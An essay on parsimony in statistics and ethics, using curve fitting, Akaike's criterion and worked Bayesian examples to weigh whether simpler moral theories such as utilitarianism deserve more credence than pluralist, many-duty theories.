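Statistics offers a clear reason to prefer theories with fewer adjustable parameters. Suppose someone measures a plant once a week with a crude ruler and gets 1.6, 5.2, 4.8 and 8.4 cm. The plant presumably didn't shrink in the third week, so some of the variation is error. She considers two models of its height h after t weeks:

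- a straight line, h = a + bt, with two adjustable parameters
- a cubic curve, h = a + bt + ct² + dt³, with four

With the right parameters, the cubic passes through all four points. The best line, h = 2t, misses them by 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 cm. For the fifth week, the line predicts 10 cm and the cubic predicts 24 cm. The cubic has fitted the errors as well as the growth, which statisticians call overfitting.

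In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy in predicting new data from the same source. His criterion gives each model the score

log L − k

where L is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting parameters, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. On average, a superfluous parameter adds about 1/2 to log L by fitting the errors, and it makes predictions of new data worse by about the same amount. Subtracting 1 for each parameter corrects for both effects.

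If the ruler's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, log L for the line is minus half the sum of its squared misses, which is −1.6. The table leaves out a constant that is the same for both models.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Score of the line | Score of the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | −1.6 − 2 = −3.6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| 0.5 cm | −6.4 − 2 = −8.4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

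The line does better with the crude ruler and the cubic with the more precise one. Simplicity helps here because the data contain errors, and it helps more when the errors are larger.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober discussed this result in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Philosophers had traditionally thought that data cannot determine what form a curve should take, and that prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must therefore settle it. Forster and Sober argued that the data can support a choice of form, because they can be used to estimate predictive accuracy.

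They also raised a possible problem for the criterion. After seeing the four points, someone could propose a model containing only the cubic that fits them perfectly. It has no adjustable parameters, so it scores 0 and beats the line. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only among models that we have reason to consider independently of the current data. John Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He denies that any universal principle of parsimony exists and thinks that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. In the example, the relevant fact would be that plants grow fairly steadily.

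### Moral intuitions as measurements

Beckstead (2013) treated ethics as a literal case of curve fitting, and credited the economist Robin Hanson with first pointing out to him that the two were similar. In his account, moral intuitions are the data, moral theories are the curves, and anything that makes an intuition depart from the truth is a source of error. He used Bayes' rule to conclude that people who expect more error should rely more on their priors.

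Suppose a prior favours a one-principle theory over a many-duty theory by 16 to 1 because it is simpler. In three test cases, the one-principle theory implies that an act is right, the many-duty theory implies that it is wrong, and intuition agrees with the many-duty theory. If intuitions are correct 80% of the time, each of these three intuitions is four times as likely under the many-duty theory as under the one-principle theory.

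| Assumption about the three intuitions | Evidence for the many-duty theory | Probability of the one-principle theory |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, correct 80% of the time | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Independent, correct 60% of the time | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Correct 80% of the time, but always right or wrong together | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

Beckstead argued that moral errors are common and tend to occur together. Past societies confidently accepted slavery. In experiments, people offered about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. They also preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. Philosophers' intuitions also changed with the order in which they read cases.

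If Beckstead is right, someone who already values simplicity should give simpler moral theories more credence than before. They should also be slower to reject a theory over a few similar counterexamples, since one bias could explain them all. But he did not try to show that simple moral theories deserve a high prior, and he acknowledged that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt this.

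Beckstead argued that methods for handling measurement error apply to moral philosophy even if it is a priori, because they apply even in mathematics. Someone who can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous might still have an imperfect way of checking particular functions. Her confidence in the general claim should then depend on how often her checks go wrong and whether they go wrong in the same way.

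McIntyre (2026) raises a harder objection in *Parsimony and Overfitting*. Parsimony protects scientists from random noise, but it does not reduce systematic bias, which is what unreliable intuitions usually reflect. If the ruler adds 3 cm to every measurement, the best line becomes h = 2t + 3. This line is as straight as before and has the same score, but it is 3 cm too high every week.

Beckstead recognised this difference. He compared biased intuitions to a compass that someone has set to point in roughly one direction, so that taking more readings won't reveal where north is. In such cases, he advised relying more on prior beliefs. That makes sense, but it leads towards the truth only if the prior is good. The success of simple curves in noisy data doesn't show that a prior favouring simple moral theories is good.

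It is also unclear what a moral theory should predict. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict more data of the same kind, which in ethics would be more intuitions. The theory with the best score might predict very well what people will say about the next case, even if what they say is false. Powers points out in *Moral Overfitting* that nobody can check a moral verdict the way a weather forecaster can check a forecast, by looking at the sky. Scientists also test models on data they have held back, but in ethics it isn't obvious which intuitions to hold back, or whether there are enough good ones to spare.

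Powers still considers overfitting a danger, and illustrates it with Kant. Kant's principle that one must always treat persons as ends does not distinguish between men and women, yet he accepted the husband's superiority to the wife. Fitting the principle to the opinions of his time would require an exception for marriage, which might then also justify inequality in pay and public life.

This example suggests that McIntyre's objection does not cover every bias. A preference for simplicity counts against biases that require a special exception, but it offers little protection against those that fit easily into a simple theory, such as "Only my own people matter," which needs no list of exceptions. Powers would use simplicity only as a tiebreaker between moral models that are equally good in other respects.

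### One principle or many duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought in 1930 that there are many basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning kindness and not harming others. Each holds unless another duty outweighs it, and no single principle lies behind them all. He put loyalty to the facts above "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity", in words that come from the passage quoted by Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*

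Ross could accept Beckstead's method and still reject his conclusion. Ross thought that the basic duties are self-evident to a mature person, as mathematical axioms are. If an intuition is correct 99% of the time, a single such intuition outweighs prior odds of 16 to 1. Some moral intuitions do seem this reliable. Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers greatly, and a second that adds many people who suffer slightly less. A theory that ranks outcomes by average welfare implies that the second hell is better. Beckstead agreed that this is a strong reason to reject the theory, even though the theory is very simple.

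Ross's opponents can reply that unity is itself evidence. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, thought the best account of simplicity in science is that simpler theories tend to make more specific predictions. If a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment, a power failure explains this better than a burnt-out bulb and an unrelated computer crash, since two separate faults could have happened at different times. If someone comes home after six months and finds both off, a power failure is still the simpler hypothesis, but its simplicity no longer matters. Separate faults are then the better explanation, because a power failure would have to be happening at that moment.

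Zhao applies similar reasoning to ethics. Suppose ten kinds of act, including injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude, are all wrong. If there are many independent duties, each kind could have been wrong or permissible, which allows 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If a single feature makes acts wrong, there are as many combinations as there are candidates for that feature, say 20. If all the combinations allowed under each hypothesis are equally likely, the actual combination is about 51 times as likely under the single-feature hypothesis as under the hypothesis of many duties.

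The result depends heavily on the even spread, which a follower of Ross need not accept. She never thought injury was as likely to be permissible as wrong. If she gives each of the ten kinds of act a 90% chance of being wrong, her theory gives the actual combination a probability of about 0.35, seven times the single-feature hypothesis's 0.05. Zhao recognises that the result also depends on how plausible one finds simple theories beforehand and how much one trusts one's intuitions.

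Huemer considered three other accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science, and concluded that none of the four supports its typical uses in philosophy. He tested them on two disputes in metaphysics, one about whether mental states are physical and the other about whether properties exist over and above the things that have them. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, defends philosophical appeals to simplicity against Huemer and against similar doubts from Sober. Huemer's cases did not include ethics, where his other three accounts fare differently:

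- **Track record:** scientists use simplicity and succeed, so it is probably a sign of truth. Moral philosophers have no comparable record of agreed discoveries.
- **No upper limit:** as with ever longer programs, ever longer lists of duties must eventually become less probable, but the most probable number could still be seven.
- **More complex theories than simple ones:** from ten candidate duties one can form 10 theories with one duty and 120 with three. If one duty and three duties are equally likely, each one-duty theory is on average 12 times as likely as each three-duty theory.

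The last of these favors a particular simple theory over a particular complex one. But it gives no reason to think there is only one duty, because it assumes from the start that one duty and three duties are equally likely.

### The complexity of human values

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex, meaning that no short program could capture them. Natural selection gave people many separate desires, and he saw no reason to expect a single principle behind them. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined a future shaped by almost all human values but not the dislike of boredom. It might consist of one superb experience repeated over and over, which most people would consider a terrible waste.

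This is consistent with Occam's razor, since observations of people can outweigh a simplicity prior. The claim's implications for ethics depend on how moral truth relates to human values.

If moral truth depends on what humans value, evidence that our values are complex is evidence that moral truth is complex too. Hedonism would then look too simple, like a theory that people eat only for sugar. But this wouldn't support any particular complex theory, because we can know that our values are complex without knowing which complications are right. A long list of values is also more likely to contain a mistake than a short one.

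If moral truth is independent of human values, the complexity of our moral intuitions is weak evidence about whether that truth is simple. Evolution would have given us complicated intuitions either way, and their complexity may even be a reason to trust them less. A moral realist and a relativist can therefore agree that human values are complex and draw opposite conclusions about simple moral theories.

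### What counts as the simplest moral theory

Even someone who accepts that the simplest moral theory is the likeliest has to decide what to count.

| What one counts | Theory with the fewest |
|---|---|
| Kinds of thing that are good in themselves | Hedonism: only pleasure |
| People whose welfare gives an agent reasons | Egoism: only the agent |
| Distinctions between one person and another | Utilitarianism: none |
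| Moral facts | Nihilism: none |
| Steps needed to reach an everyday verdict | Common-sense morality |

A theory that is short to state can still take a lot of work to apply. The last row reflects Zhao's point that people usually make ordinary moral judgments without effort, while a utilitarian might need long calculations.

In *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021), Chappell questioned whether the number of kinds of good is the natural thing to count when judging a theory's simplicity, as hedonists might say. Hedonists presumably shouldn't expect the world to contain fewer pleasures merely because that would mean fewer valuable things. Once a theory admits a type of thing, the number of instances may not matter. But pluralists can then say that everyone already admits the property of being good for someone, so it may not matter how many kinds of thing have that property.

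A universal prior would count only program length, but one reference machine might have a short word for pleasure and another a short word for fairness. Also, the theories in the table are short only because they use words like "pleasure" and "welfare" for things that nobody knows how to specify in a program.

### Parsimony and nihilism

Zhao calls nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, supremely simple and consistent, but notes that error theorists accept it for other reasons. The argument from parsimony instead applies Occam's razor to Harman's observation: if evolution and upbringing can explain moral intuitions without moral facts, there are probably no such facts.

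Huemer's treatment of properties suggests a reply. On his preferred account, a theory's simplicity counts in its favour only if the theory could have failed to fit the data but fits them. Psychology and evolution could have explained many different moral intuitions, including many that people do not have. They do make some more specific predictions, such as that people will favour their relatives. But a moral realist can accept the same biology and make the same predictions, so the success of these predictions does not favour nihilism over realism.

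Suppose the prior favours nihilism over realism by 1,000 to 1, and each of ten shared intuitions is twice as likely if there are moral facts that people can detect. If the intuitions are independent, together they favour realism by 1,024 to 1 and roughly cancel the prior. If they all have one source, they favour realism by only 2 to 1. If moral facts have no connection with intuitions, causal or otherwise, the intuitions don't favour realism at all. The argument for nihilism therefore depends heavily on whether people can detect moral facts, which simplicity can't settle.

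### A shared prior over moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, where theories are comparable, she should choose the act a with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

Σ P(T) · C(a, T)

Here P(T) is the probability of theory T, and C(a, T) is how strongly T supports act a. Suppose a one-principle theory has a probability of 0.8 and assigns a value of 4 to killing one patient to save five, while a many-duty theory has a probability of 0.2 and assigns it −50. If refusing has a value of 0 on both theories, killing the patient has an expected value of 3.2 − 10 = −6.8, so she should refuse. An agent may therefore act against the simpler theory even when her prior strongly favors it.

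If nihilism gives every act the same value, as the constant utility function does, it makes no difference to this calculation. Even if its probability is 0.9, the other theories keep their relative weights and rank the acts as before. The result depends on putting theories on a common scale, which raises the same difficulty as comparing goals.

If people shared a prior over both moral theories and how reliable intuitions are, they would agree once each had learned everything the others knew, because one person's intuition would be evidence for all of them.

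A shared preference for simplicity is not enough to make people agree on a moral theory. In the example with three test cases, two people have the same intuitions and the same prior odds of 16 to 1 for the one-principle theory. The one who thinks intuitions are correct 80% of the time gives the theory a probability of 0.20, while the one who thinks they are correct 60% of the time gives it 0.83. Checking how often moral intuitions are correct requires some prior knowledge of what is right. Odds of 16 to 1 also correspond to a difference of only four bits in description length, which a change of reference machine could easily reverse.

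Suppose a distant species has the opposite intuitions about all three cases. If both species regard all the intuitions as independent and equally reliable, the intuitions cancel out and everyone returns to odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the one-principle theory. If each species considers its own intuitions 80% reliable and the other's worthless, humans will give that theory a probability of 0.20 and the other species will give it 0.999. This requires their priors to differ about whom to trust. "Trust humans" and "trust the other species" may be equally simple rules.

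### What would show that simplicity tracks moral truth

A direct test would need moral truths that people know without relying on simplicity. It could use questions on which opinion has changed, such as slavery and the position of women, and check whether simpler theories gave better answers than complex ones that fitted opinion at the time equally well. Beckstead mentions that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill held enlightened views on slavery, women and animals, whereas Aristotle endorsed slavery. The test would also have to include simple theories that gave wrong answers, such as the view that whatever a ruler commands is right.

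Such a test would also treat today's moral opinions as correct, though they may themselves be biased. Even if it succeeded, it might support only one kind of simplicity, because the historical examples mostly involve removing distinctions between people. They do not show that pleasure is the only good. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1991 for rejecting moral distinctions that no more general distinction explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction by skin colour. Zhao replies that many people, even on reflection, accept other distinctions of this kind, such as that between doing and allowing harm.

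Without a test, one could still defend simplicity as evidence by explaining why moral truths would be simple. Moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, can point to the success of simple explanations elsewhere in nature. Zhao notes that non-naturalists, who place moral facts outside the natural world, don't have this reason to expect simplicity. According to Zhao, people who deny that there are moral truths may have no justification for letting a simple theory override their intuitions. An appeal to simplicity is therefore unlikely to persuade them that moral truths exist.
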